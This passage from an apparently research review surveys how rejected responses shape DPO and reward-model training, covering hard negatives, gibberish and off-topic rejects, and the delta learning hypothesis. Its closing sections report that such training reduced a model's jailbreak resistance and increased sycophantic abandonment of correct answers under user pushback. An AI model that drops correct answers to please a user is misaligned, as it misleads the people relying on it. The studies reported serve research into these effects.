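Gao and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs, adding pairs from easiest to most difficult. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. Wrong labels alone would not explain why larger models benefit from pairs that hurt smaller ones. Both explanations can be right if capacity is the limit in the middle of the difficulty range and wrong labels are concentrated at the end. The examples printed in the paper fit this account, since pairs near the 60% mark have correct labels but require skills such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino.

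Difficult pairs can lower chat scores and still teach a model something about arithmetic, so chat benchmarks alone don't show the full effect of leaving them out. On GSM8K, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before DPO, 30.4% after DPO on all of UltraFeedback, 28.6% after DPO on the easiest 60%, and 14.5% after DPO on the easier half. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a loss of the required answer format, but they also note that mathematical pairs tend to be among the difficult ones. The other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with the easier half than with all the data.

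### Different meanings of "hard"

Pang and colleagues attribute the harm to likelihood displacement, arguing that pairs with close ratings contain similar responses. Their own measurements cast doubt on this, since responses with close ratings were, if anything, further apart in an embedding model than responses with very different ratings. They suspect a flaw in the embedding model, but two good answers to an open question can easily have equal ratings and still be very different. The losses designed to prevent displacement also scored poorly, which casts further doubt on the displacement explanation.

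The definition of "hard" changes the results considerably. Pang and colleagues' method scored 14.4 when they selected hard pairs by rating, 8.8 when they used embedding distance, and 7.1 when they used a reward model's scores. The experiments in mathematics, puzzles and chat differ even more in what they count as hard.

| Experiment | What "hard" means | Source of the labels | Effect of hard pairs under DPO |
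|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | a wrong answer the model is likely to write | known answers | better than easy pairs |
| ARC puzzles | a slightly altered solution | known answers | better than no DPO |
| Chat, by loss | a preference that other pairs fail to predict | AI ratings | mostly worse |
| Chat, by rating | two responses of similar quality | AI ratings | worse |

Hard negatives helped when the rejected response was certainly wrong and did harm when the label was a matter of opinion. A zero-floor function is an example of the first kind. It should clearly lose to the chosen program, even though the two look alike. A pair of equally good essays is an example of the second kind, and no amount of model capacity would reveal a fault in the rejected one.

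The results probably conflict mainly because the quality of the labels differs, but the experiments also differ in tasks, models and tests. A cleaner experiment would swap the labels on a known share of the hard mathematics pairs and measure how quickly the advantage disappears. Even reliable labels may not be enough. In programming, Cai and colleagues ran tests to confirm that every reject was wrong, yet rejects from smaller models worked better than the trained model's own mistakes.

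## Does gibberish work as well as real wrong answers?

Cai and colleagues also ran a control that most studies of preference training omit, replacing the wrong programs with gibberish of the same length and changing nothing else. Gibberish added almost nothing for three of the four model sizes, while real wrong code improved the model at all four. This counts against the idea that any bad text works equally well. But wrong code written for a different problem gave more than half of the benefit at every size, so most of the benefit did not depend on the code being a failed attempt at the given problem.

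### Five versions of the same training

The models in training, which Cai and colleagues call students, were Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each student first learned from GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then made one pass of DPO through another 24,248 problems. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o program that passed its tests. For each size of student, the starting model, prompts, chosen responses and training settings stayed the same across five versions:

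- chosen responses only, with more supervised fine-tuning and no rejects
- gibberish of the same length as the real rejects
- shuffled code, which is the moved code below with its tokens in random order
- moved code, meaning a smaller model's wrong program for some other problem
- matched code, meaning a smaller model's wrong program for the same problem

For the prompt about the largest item in a list, the rejected response moved from another prompt might be a faulty program for counting vowels. Cai and colleagues renamed the main function in each moved program to suit the new prompt, so the name would not reveal the mismatch, and kept the program only if it failed the new problem's tests. The shuffled version would contain the same `for`, `return` and `vowels`, but would no longer be a program.

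The students then wrote four programs for each of 5,000 new problems. The table shows the percentage that passed the tests.

| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses only | 56.30 | 60.89 | 64.50 | 65.00 |
| Gibberish | 57.37 | 60.92 | 64.52 | 65.24 |
| Shuffled code | 57.90 | 61.65 | 65.20 | 65.69 |
| Moved code | 58.65 | 61.97 | 65.25 | 66.36 |
| Matched code | 58.53 | 62.63 | 65.53 | 67.53 |

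### What each step adds

Subtracting each row from the one below it shows what each ingredient of a real wrong answer contributes, in percentage points.

| Ingredient | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a reject at all | 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Code tokens | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Order and syntax | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| The right prompt | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 1.17 |

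The oddest result is in the second row. Rejecting code tokens in random order worked better than rejecting gibberish at every size, even though such tokens aren't a wrong answer to anything. Cai and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary of code has some corrective value of its own, but they don't explain how it works.

The effect of a particular mistake should show up mostly in the last row, because whether a program is right usually depends on the prompt. Restoring the prompt did nothing for the smallest student but accounted for nearly half of the largest student's total gain. Larger students might be better at using particular mistakes, though the figures don't rise steadily with size.

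Even the last row mixes the effect of the fault with other effects, because a matched reject is also on topic and shares far more with the chosen program than a vowel counter does. One could separate them by repairing each matched reject with the smallest edit that makes it pass, then training with the repaired version as the reject. If that worked equally well, the fault was irrelevant.

Some mistakes, such as a loop that never ends, are visible without the prompt. These could have contributed to the score for moved code, but probably not much. For the 14B student, Cai and colleagues also scrambled the moved programs, which kept the Python syntax valid but destroyed what they did. The student scored 61.84, only 0.13 points below its score with the intact programs.

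All these differences are small, and each figure comes from one training run. A later experiment trained the 14B student again on new rejects from the same sources, using about four fifths of the prompts. Scores moved by 0.16 to 0.55 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. A difference of 0.3 could easily be chance, but the 1.17 points at 72B probably are not. The matched scores are also slightly inflated, because Cai and colleagues built each student's controls around the source of rejects that had already scored best in the matched setting.

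The order of the rows is better evidence than the size of any single difference between them. Gibberish, shuffled code and moved code ranked in that order for all four students, which would happen by chance about once in 1,300 tries.

The comparison with the version trained on chosen responses alone is less reliable, because that version used DPO's learning rate, a tenth of the rate in the first round of fine-tuning. A higher rate might have narrowed the gap. The test also counts only working programs, so it doesn't measure whether the student models can detect faulty ones.

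### Gibberish falls furthest

Gibberish rejects lost more implicit reward during training than moved or matched rejects, and they were the least useful. This fits the DPO loss, under which long gibberish soon reaches a large margin and then adds little to the gradient. The student can therefore reach a low loss on these pairs without changing how it programs.

The exception is the 7B student, which got about half of its total gain from gibberish. Cai and colleagues don't explain this, but the squeezing effect might. It moves probability towards the model's most likely output, which helps if that output is usually better than the alternatives. After training on chosen responses alone, the 7B student solved 59.6% of problems with greedy decoding but only 56.3% when it sampled at random, a gap of 3.3 points. The gap was about 1.5 points for the other students, so they had less to gain from producing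 their most likely outputs more often. A greedy score for the gibberish run would test this explanation, since squeezing should improve the sampled score more than the greedy one.

### Why smaller models' mistakes worked better

Developers often use a model's own mistakes as rejects because these are the errors it makes. Cai and colleagues compared a student's own mistakes with those of smaller Qwen models in 18 combinations of student and source. Using the smaller model's mistakes as rejects gave the student a higher average programming score in all 18. The table shows the results for the 14B student. Its second column is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the student assigned to each token of the rejects before DPO.

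| Source of rejects | Probability per token | Greedy | Average of four samples | Solved at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chosen responses only) | | 62.5 | 60.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.5B | 0.68 | 64.2 | 62.5 | 73.5 |
| 1.5B | 0.76 | 63.6 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| 3B | 0.75 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| 7B | 0.80 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 73.1 |
| 14B, before fine-tuning | 0.80 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 72.3 |
| 14B, after fine-tuning | 0.92 | 63.3 | 58.2 | 73.7 |

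In the last row, the result depends heavily on the metric. Before DPO, this student scored 61.7 with greedy decoding, averaged 60.2 over four samples and solved 72.4% of problems at least once. Training against its own latest mistakes raised the greedy score and the share of problems solved at least once, but lowered the average by 2 points. The samples became more varied and more of them were wrong, roughly as expected, since pushing down probable text spreads probability over the alternatives.

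At 72B, the advantage of training on smaller models' mistakes almost disappears under greedy decoding. Students trained on those mistakes scored 68.1 to 68.6, while students trained on the 72B model's own mistakes scored 68.3 with mistakes from before fine-tuning and 68.0 with mistakes from after it. For the largest student, smaller models' mistakes therefore mainly made sampled answers more reliable.

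The results in mathematics show the same pattern, but it is weaker. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 14B student scored 82.1 after more training on chosen responses alone and about 81 with its own mistakes as the rejected responses. It scored 82.0 to 83.2 with mistakes from smaller Qwen models, and up to 84.6 with mistakes from small Llama models. But at 72B, mistakes from three of the four smaller Qwen models led to very slightly lower scores than the student's own mistakes. Cai and colleagues did not report the gibberish control in mathematics, so the evidence that it fails comes only from code.

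The usual diagnostics would not have shown which rejects were better. Training the 14B student against the 3B model's mistakes made it better at programming than training it against its own latest mistakes, but also caused more likelihood displacement. On 512 fixed problems, the chosen programs' log-probability fell by an average of 10.2 with the 3B model's mistakes and 6.8 with the student's own.

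### How unlikely is unlikely?

Cai and colleagues suspected that the student's own mistakes were too probable to be useful. To test this without changing the source of the rejects, they had each of five models write eight candidate rejects per problem and scored every candidate by its probability under the 14B student. They built three datasets from these candidates: one favouring improbable candidates, one favouring probable ones, and one selected at random. They kept a problem only if the three selected programs passed the same share of tests and were within 32 tokens of each other in length.

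Training against improbable candidates beat training against probable ones for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points. The two groups of candidates barely differed in source, length or share of tests passed, so this is fairly good evidence that probability itself matters.

However, differences in probability can't be the main reason that smaller models' mistakes worked better. Randomly selected rejects from the 3B model and the improbable ones from the 14B model had the same average probability, 0.70 per token, but the 3B rejects gave a score of 62.9 and the 14B rejects gave 59.9. In the table above, rejects from the 7B model and the original 14B model were also about equally probable, but their scores differ by 2 points. Something else about the smaller models' programs must account for most of the gap, perhaps their lower quality or a recognisable style.

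The squeezing effect is worst when the rejected text is very improbable. The improbable rejects that helped most were not that improbable, so their benefit is compatible with this effect. For the 7B student, they came from the 0.5B model and had a typical probability of 0.69 per token, compared with 0.91 for the student's own latest mistakes. Random characters might average 0.0001. The 0.5B model's programs were fluent code that the student could well have written.

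DPO also pushes harder on less probable tokens. If every token had the typical probability, the push, before multiplying by the pair's weight, would be 0.31 on the small model's code and 0.09 on the student's own. Moderately improbable rejects therefore get a stronger push than probable ones, without being so improbable that the push mostly moves probability elsewhere. The best score in the reselection test, 63.3, came from its least probable rejects, at about 0.50 per token. Nothing between those and gibberish was tested, so it's unclear how improbable rejects can get before the advantage ends.

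### Useful and harmful movement

Cai and colleagues use their simplified model of DPO, in which every response has a list of feature scores $\phi$, to describe what makes a reject useful. Let $\hat{u}$ be the direction in which a small change in the model would most improve its performance on the task. They measure each reject against a comparison set, such as gibberish, whose average features are $\bar{\phi}_0$:

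$$k = \langle \hat{u},\ \bar{\phi}_0 - \phi \rangle$$

If $k$ is positive, using this reject in place of the comparison moves the model further in the useful direction, and if $k$ is negative, it moves the model the wrong way. For a whole source of rejects, let $a$ be the average absolute value of $k$, and $c$ the share of that movement that goes the wrong way. The net useful movement per reject is $a(1-2c)$. For example, three rejects with $k$ of 3, 1 and −2 have $a = 2$ and $c = 1/3$, so the net movement is 2/3. A source can fail because its rejects hardly move the model or because their effects cancel.

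The earlier programming example shows why the same near miss can help one student but not another. The scores for selection and floor were (−1, 0) for the smallest-item function, (1, 1) for the zero-floor function, which is the near miss, and (0, 0) for unrelated text, the comparison here. Suppose a student often fails to pick the maximum, so that $\hat{u} = (1, 0)$. Then $k$ is 1 for the smallest-item function and −1 for the near miss, because rejecting the near miss gives no push towards the maximum, whereas rejecting unrelated text does. If a student always picks the maximum but habitually adds the zero, then $\hat{u} = (0, -1)$, and only the near miss helps, with a $k$ of 1 compared with 0 for the smallest-item function.

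The theory supports a guarantee of the form

$$\text{gain} \ge K\,a(1-2c) - E$$

where $K$ grows in proportion to the total amount of training and $E$ with its square. The guarantee is therefore useful only for short training, and nobody can measure $a$ or $c$ directly in a real model. It explains the results after the fact better than it predicts them.

One prediction did roughly hold, namely that mixing two sources should change the net movement in proportion to the mixture. Cai and colleagues replaced the original 14B model's mistakes with those of a 1B Llama model, a quarter of the data at a time, and the 14B student's score rose from 59.7 to 61.6, 62.0, 62.7 and finally 63.3. More than half of the improvement came with the first quarter, so a developer could get much of the benefit by replacing only some of the rejected responses.

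### Specific faults and cut-off answers

In a smaller experiment with DPO, the content of the mistake mattered more. *RAPO-Sol* (2026) trained three models to write Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, using three kinds of faulty code as rejected responses. It scored the models with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of their code matches a reference program. Compared with the models before DPO, training against surface-level changes to the code changed the score by 0.1, 1.1 and −1.0 points, and training against general logical faults raised it by about 0.3 points for each model. Training against faults specific to Solidity, such as errors in validating inputs or transferring money, raised it by 4.6, 3.5 and 2.5 points.

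These gaps are much larger than those between moved and matched code in Cai and colleagues' experiment. But a program can resemble the reference and still fail, or work without resembling it. Training against Solidity-specific faults may have taught the models which expressions belong in a contract without teaching them why. The comparison would be more convincing if it ran tests on the programs, as Cai and colleagues did.

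*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut off the ends of both responses in each pair and left the rest unchanged. It found that reward models trained on the shortened responses could still assess full ones, and that DPO models trained on them could still write full ones. The models can't have learned from mistakes in the missing parts, so much of what they learned must have come from the openings. Because both responses were cut, the experiment doesn't show what a model learns from rejecting an unfinished answer in favour of a complete one.

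### Off-topic rejects in reward models

Reward models test ranking more directly, since they only score responses. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained one to score captions for images. They kept a vision-language model fixed and trained only a small linear layer that turned its internal state into a score. When every reject was a caption from another image, the reward model ranked 99% of its training pairs correctly, yet it did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark of human preferences. What it learned from rejects that changed one fact in the true caption, such as the colour of a fence, did carry over to the benchmark.

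The result from noise-contrastive estimation explains the difference if we treat the rejects as the noise. When the rejects are captions of random images, their distribution depends only on how common each caption is overall, so the best score measures how strongly a caption and the image go together. "Two brown horses beside a blue fence" goes with a photograph of horses almost as strongly as the correct caption, which has a red fence, so the model gains little from checking the fence's color. An edited caption has the same topic, length and style as the original, so the model can tell them apart only by the changed fact.

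The same thing happened when the reward model had to judge generated images. Training on mismatched images gave an accuracy of 52.7%, no better than the 53.2% it would get by always guessing the more common label. Training on images made from a prompt with one altered detail gave 56.0%.

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) had already found a similar weakness in a classifier that judges whether a reply fits a conversation. The classifier was a version of BERT trained on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges, with replies from other conversations as bad examples. It was 88.3% accurate at telling good replies from random ones. But it also accepted 69.3% of good replies after their words were jumbled, and 60.1% when only the nouns remained. It had learned to detect off-topic replies but often failed to detect nonsense.

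A reward model can still learn something useful from mismatched text if the mismatch is hard enough to spot. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web pages into openings and continuations. They trained reward models to prefer each opening's true continuation to those of other openings in the same batch, without anyone labelling text as good or bad. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved by up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer better answers, and by up to 16.1 points on the test's mathematics questions.

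Most of the gain depended on how Fan and colleagues cut the text. When they cut only between sentences, the overall gain fell to 0.8 points. They attribute the drop to the rejects, because cutting this way discarded many passages and left batches of unrelated text. When they allowed cuts anywhere, many of the rejects came from nearby parts of the same page, so the model had to follow the argument to rule them out. But when a cut falls in the middle of a sentence, the model can also use grammar to rule out rejects, so closeness of topic may not fully explain the gain.

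The resulting reward models could also choose between answers to real problems. One of them, which had not been trained on any solutions labelled as wrong, picked from up to 32 solutions by a Llama model to each school mathematics problem. Its best accuracy was about 5 points higher than that of an untrained reward model. A reward model can therefore rank solutions well without training on examples of the mistakes they contain, at least when it has already learned a lot of mathematics.

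*OffsetBias* (2024) makes off-topic rejects harder to tell from correct answers. It asks a language model to write a similar instruction whose correct answer looks right for the original instruction but isn't. For "return the largest item", the new instruction could be "return the item furthest from zero". A correct program for the new instruction also returns the largest item in any list of positive numbers, so an off-topic reject made this way can be almost correct.

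Even easy off-topic rejects can be useful when added to ordinary pairs. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 700,000 preference pairs and added pairs in which the rejected response was written for a different prompt. If chosen responses often use bold type, a reward model can do well by favouring bold type without using the prompt. When it must also reject good answers to other prompts that use bold type too, bold type no longer identifies the chosen response. They also added pairs in which both responses were off-topic, and labelled these as ties.

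Many of the new pairs were too easy to be worth training on. Liu and colleagues checked half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept the third or so on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The new reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same test, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The off-topic rejects apparently taught the model to rely more on the prompt and less on formatting, but did not improve its judgement of mathematics or code.

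## Must the rejected response be wrong, or only worse?

In the experiments on gibberish and hard negatives, most rejects were failures, such as a program that failed its tests or a caption for a different picture. Rejects in real preference data need not be failures. For example, when a large model writes every chosen response and a small one writes every reject, nobody checks that the small model made a mistake. If such pairs still improve a model, the improvement can't depend on every reject containing an error.

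### Learning from a difference

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the gap in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model. They hypothesize that preference training on some naturally occurring pairs makes a model better than the chosen responses, even though those responses are no better than what the model already writes. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would do harm or at best not help.

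The first test measured the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. When prompts asked for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 on average. It also wrote the training responses, when told to include an exact number of sections.

| Training | Sections in chosen | Sections in rejected | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | | 4.4 |
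| Fine-tuning | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

An answer with two bold sections isn't wrong, and the chosen answers had fewer sections than the model usually wrote. If the model had learned only that two sections are bad, it could have stayed at about six. Instead, it put nearly every word in bold. It had learned to write more sections, and the pairs contained no information about where to stop, since no chosen or rejected response had 81 sections. Training on pairs with equal numbers of sections hardly changed the count, so DPO doesn't add sections by itself.

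### Weak teachers

Quality is harder to define than a count of headings. Geng and colleagues tested ordinary answers by training Llama-3.1-8B with its own greedy-decoded answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed, and to 62.7 when the model was fine-tuned on its own answers. The gain of 0.4 could be noise, but the 1.1-point difference between the original and reversed labels is better evidence because both runs used the same texts.

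In their largest experiment, Geng and colleagues simplified the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers collected responses from many strong models and had GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but used one small model to generate all the chosen responses and a smaller one to generate all the rejected ones. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

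| Preference data | Average of the chosen model | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | several strong models | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset therefore matched the expensive one. The 0.4 difference means little, because in both cases the developers picked the best of several runs with different random seeds.

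On competition mathematics, Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, scores 63.1 and the starting model scores 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 brought it closer to a better model. The result on AlpacaEval 2 fits the hypothesis better, because the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1 even though Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 17.8.

Many of the rejected responses were probably fine. GPT-4o's choice matched the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs, so the rejected response may have been the better one in up to a fifth of them. Replacing the labels with GPT-4o's choices gave an average of 62.9, which was no improvement.

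Other rejected responses were obviously bad. The smallest models wrote longer responses on average, which led Geng and colleagues to suspect that these models sometimes repeated tokens until they reached the length limit. This repetition doesn't seem to explain the gains, because the responses from Qwen 0.5B were by far the longest and produced the smallest improvement. However, they were paired with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, the weakest model used to generate chosen responses.

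A rejected response can also be too good. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models as sources of chosen and rejected responses, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The student model's performance rose with the average rating gap between the paired models, up to a gap of about 0.55 points, then levelled off. But training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model left it worse than before training. The probabilities of both responses fell, and the researchers suggest that this is especially harmful when both are much better than what the student writes.

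### How wrong labels can cancel out

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each input is a random point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and its correct label, 0 or 1, depends on which side of a plane it lies. A vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the plane represents the correct rule. The student and its two teachers have vectors of their own, and the smaller the angle between a model's vector and $\theta^*$, the more labels it gets right. The better teacher, $\theta_c$, supplies the chosen label for each input, and the worse one, $\theta_r$, supplies the reject. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student in the direction

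$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where dividing by $\|\theta\|$ scales each vector to length one. The better teacher is closer to $\theta^*$, so this difference always has a positive component along $\theta^*$, however poor both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' own errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are usually almost perpendicular to the student's errors, so a moderate amount of training improves the student. Training for too long makes it fit the teachers' errors.

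Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student. If the teachers' vectors have nothing in common except their components along $\theta^*$, only the better teacher is right on about 27% of inputs, and only the worse teacher is right on about 17%. The teachers agree on the remaining inputs, so those preference pairs have no effect. Nearly two fifths of the preference pairs that affect the student therefore reject the correct label. The rejected labels would be a very unreliable list of mistakes to avoid, but the preference pairs still move the student in the right direction on average.

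In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar amount of label noise in real data. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers to GSM8K problems from three pairs of weaker models. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the larger model had written it only about two thirds of the time. Qwen3-8B's average over four benchmarks still rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2. But only about a fifth of the answer pairs contained exactly one correct answer, so the other pairs may have provided much of the useful signal.

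### Olmo 3 and a failure to match

Delta learning supplied about half of the preference data for Olmo 3. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the data consisted of 125,000 pairs in which a Qwen3 32B response is preferred to one from Qwen3 0.6B, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

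*Olmo 3* reports that the developers first updated the OLMo 2 recipe by using better models to write the responses, but this brought no improvement over the old data. The better models presumably wrote better rejected responses too, which would have kept the quality gap within each pair small. The judged pairs became much more useful once the developers selected responses to widen that gap. The judged pairs and the size-based pairs improved performance on different tasks, and combining them worked best.

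Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from size-based pairs in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They kept the prompts from a set of OLMo 2 preference data and regenerated the responses with one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

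The models that wrote the chosen responses were at least four times as large as this student, so poor chosen responses are an unlikely cause. Curci and colleagues blame consistent differences in style between the two generators, which let the student identify the chosen response regardless of its quality. When Geng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student, their data had matched the results of OLMo 2's, with an average score of 55.0 against 54.8. The size of the student, the choice of teachers or the benchmarks could explain the disagreement.

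### Right and wrong in every combination

If rejected responses teach a model about errors, training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones should make it worse. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Delta* with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model that solves problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. They built four datasets from the same 3,500 mathematics problems, one for each combination of right and wrong final answers in the chosen and rejected responses. A 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote all the responses.

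| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | Science and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Right | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.63 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9 | 57.09 |

The model scored about 71.1 in mathematics before training, so all four datasets improved it, even the one with wrong answers as the chosen responses and right answers as the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns is about the quality of the reasoning, not whether the answer is correct. A long solution can reach a wrong answer through one slip near the end even if the rest is sound, and bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer.

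This explanation has a problem. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, so if two right answers were ordered arbitrarily, the better reasoning should have been in the rejected response as often as in the chosen one. The pairs would then have shown no average difference in reasoning for the model to learn. And if right answers tend to have better reasoning, training the model to prefer wrong answers should have made its reasoning worse.

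A general effect of DPO could explain the gains more simply. We can estimate its size from two runs with opposite labels. Suppose the labels change the score by $d$ in one run and $-d$ in the other, and the rest of the training changes it by $g$ in both. Then $d$ is half the difference between the two scores, and $g$ is their average minus the starting score. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics results, $d$ is at most 0.55 and $g$ is at least 1.35. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with the 8B and 3B models, $d$ is also 0.55, but $g$ is −0.15. So the labels had an effect in both cases, but most of the gain in Lee and colleagues' experiment didn't depend on them.

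Two ordinary causes could produce such a gain. The squeezing effect concentrates probability on a model's most likely outputs, which can raise accuracy when answers are sampled at random, as they were here. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from shortly before training converged. If they chose it by benchmark score, the comparison favoured the trained models, because each was scored at several checkpoints and the starting model only once.

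A control with random labels would help separate these explanations. A coin flip would decide which response in each pair to prefer, while the prompts, responses and amount of training stayed the same. The researchers would pick checkpoints using separate problems and repeat the whole procedure with several seeds. If the coin-flip models also reached about 72.5, the gain would not depend on what was wrong with the rejected responses. Testing the original model at a lower sampling temperature would show how much of the gain more concentrated sampling can produce without training.

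The scores outside mathematics give slightly more support to the idea that errors matter. Averaged over the chosen responses, the score was 57.18 after training against wrong answers and 56.68 after training against right ones. Whether the chosen answer was right changed the score by only 0.13. One would expect this if the model learned to avoid flawed reasoning, but a difference of half a point is too small to be conclusive.

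Lee and colleagues then looked for the features of a pair that help most. Another model rated 16,500 pairs of solutions, written by a 32B and a 3B model, for qualities such as factual accuracy, correct arithmetic and step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). The researchers then trained the student on the pairs with the largest gap in each quality. Selecting by step coherence most consistently gave the best or nearly the best results. On hard mathematics problems, training on 5,000 pairs selected by any one of the qualities gave a score within 0.65 points of training on the full set.

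This suggests the model could be learning about faulty steps rather than wrong answers. However, the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence overlapped by 87.1% with the top 1,000 for a sensible overall strategy, so the experiment can't separate the two. It also didn't include a random selection of the same size for comparison, so we can't tell how much choosing pairs by these scores helped.

### How much do the rejects matter?

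Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately, using the same starting model as the Tülu 3 experiment. A reward model sorted five responses per prompt into best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs, for prompts from two datasets. The starting model scored 12.7.

| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
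|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

When the best response was always chosen, replacing the worst rejected responses with good ones lowered the score by only 2.9 points on UltraFeedback. When the worst response was always rejected, using low-quality chosen responses lowered the score by 10.7 points. Rejecting the second-best of five responses still produced most of the improvement, so the rejected responses did not have to be bad.

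The imbalance depends partly on the benchmark. On the other four tests, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, improving the chosen responses added an average of 2.9 points with UltraFeedback, and making the rejected responses worse added 2.2. With Open Assistant 2, the gains were 2.4 and 0.3 points.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the rejected ones to widen the quality gap between them. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.8 points in one comparison and 1.4 in another. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised it by 7.1 and 8.7 points.

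They also explain why rejects can become almost irrelevant when the model keeps generating them during training. If $\beta$ is small, every pair has nearly the same weight. The average direction in which the rejects push the model is then proportional to

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one. The pushes against individual responses cancel out, which leaves fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a weak pull towards the reference model. In practice, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on UltraFeedback and plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses scored 35.8. On Open Assistant 2 the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The cancellation requires random samples of the model's current output. If a developer keeps only the wrong ones as rejects, the pushes no longer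 cancel.

The bold-section experiment clearly shows that DPO can make a model much better than its chosen responses, at least for a simple feature. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect this, but their data could hardly have revealed such an effect. Their best chosen responses were so much better than the student's that imitation alone nearly tripled its score. Geng and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which imitation does little or makes the student worse, so any improvement has to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

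### What the direction contains

Two teachers differ in many ways, and a student can learn any of those differences. Geng and colleagues found that training a student to prefer Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's lowered its average resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. They suggest that the student learned this from its teachers, since Qwen 3B resists jailbreaks less well than Qwen 1.5B. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training on Llama 3B over Llama 1B also lowered the student's score, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B.

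Blank and colleagues found a clearer case in the Olmo 3 data. They measured how often a model answers a factual question correctly and then abandons the answer because the user objects. Before DPO, the student model did this in 12% of cases. Qwen3 32B does it 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training the student to prefer the 32B model's responses to the 0.6B model's raised its rate to 35%, while reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

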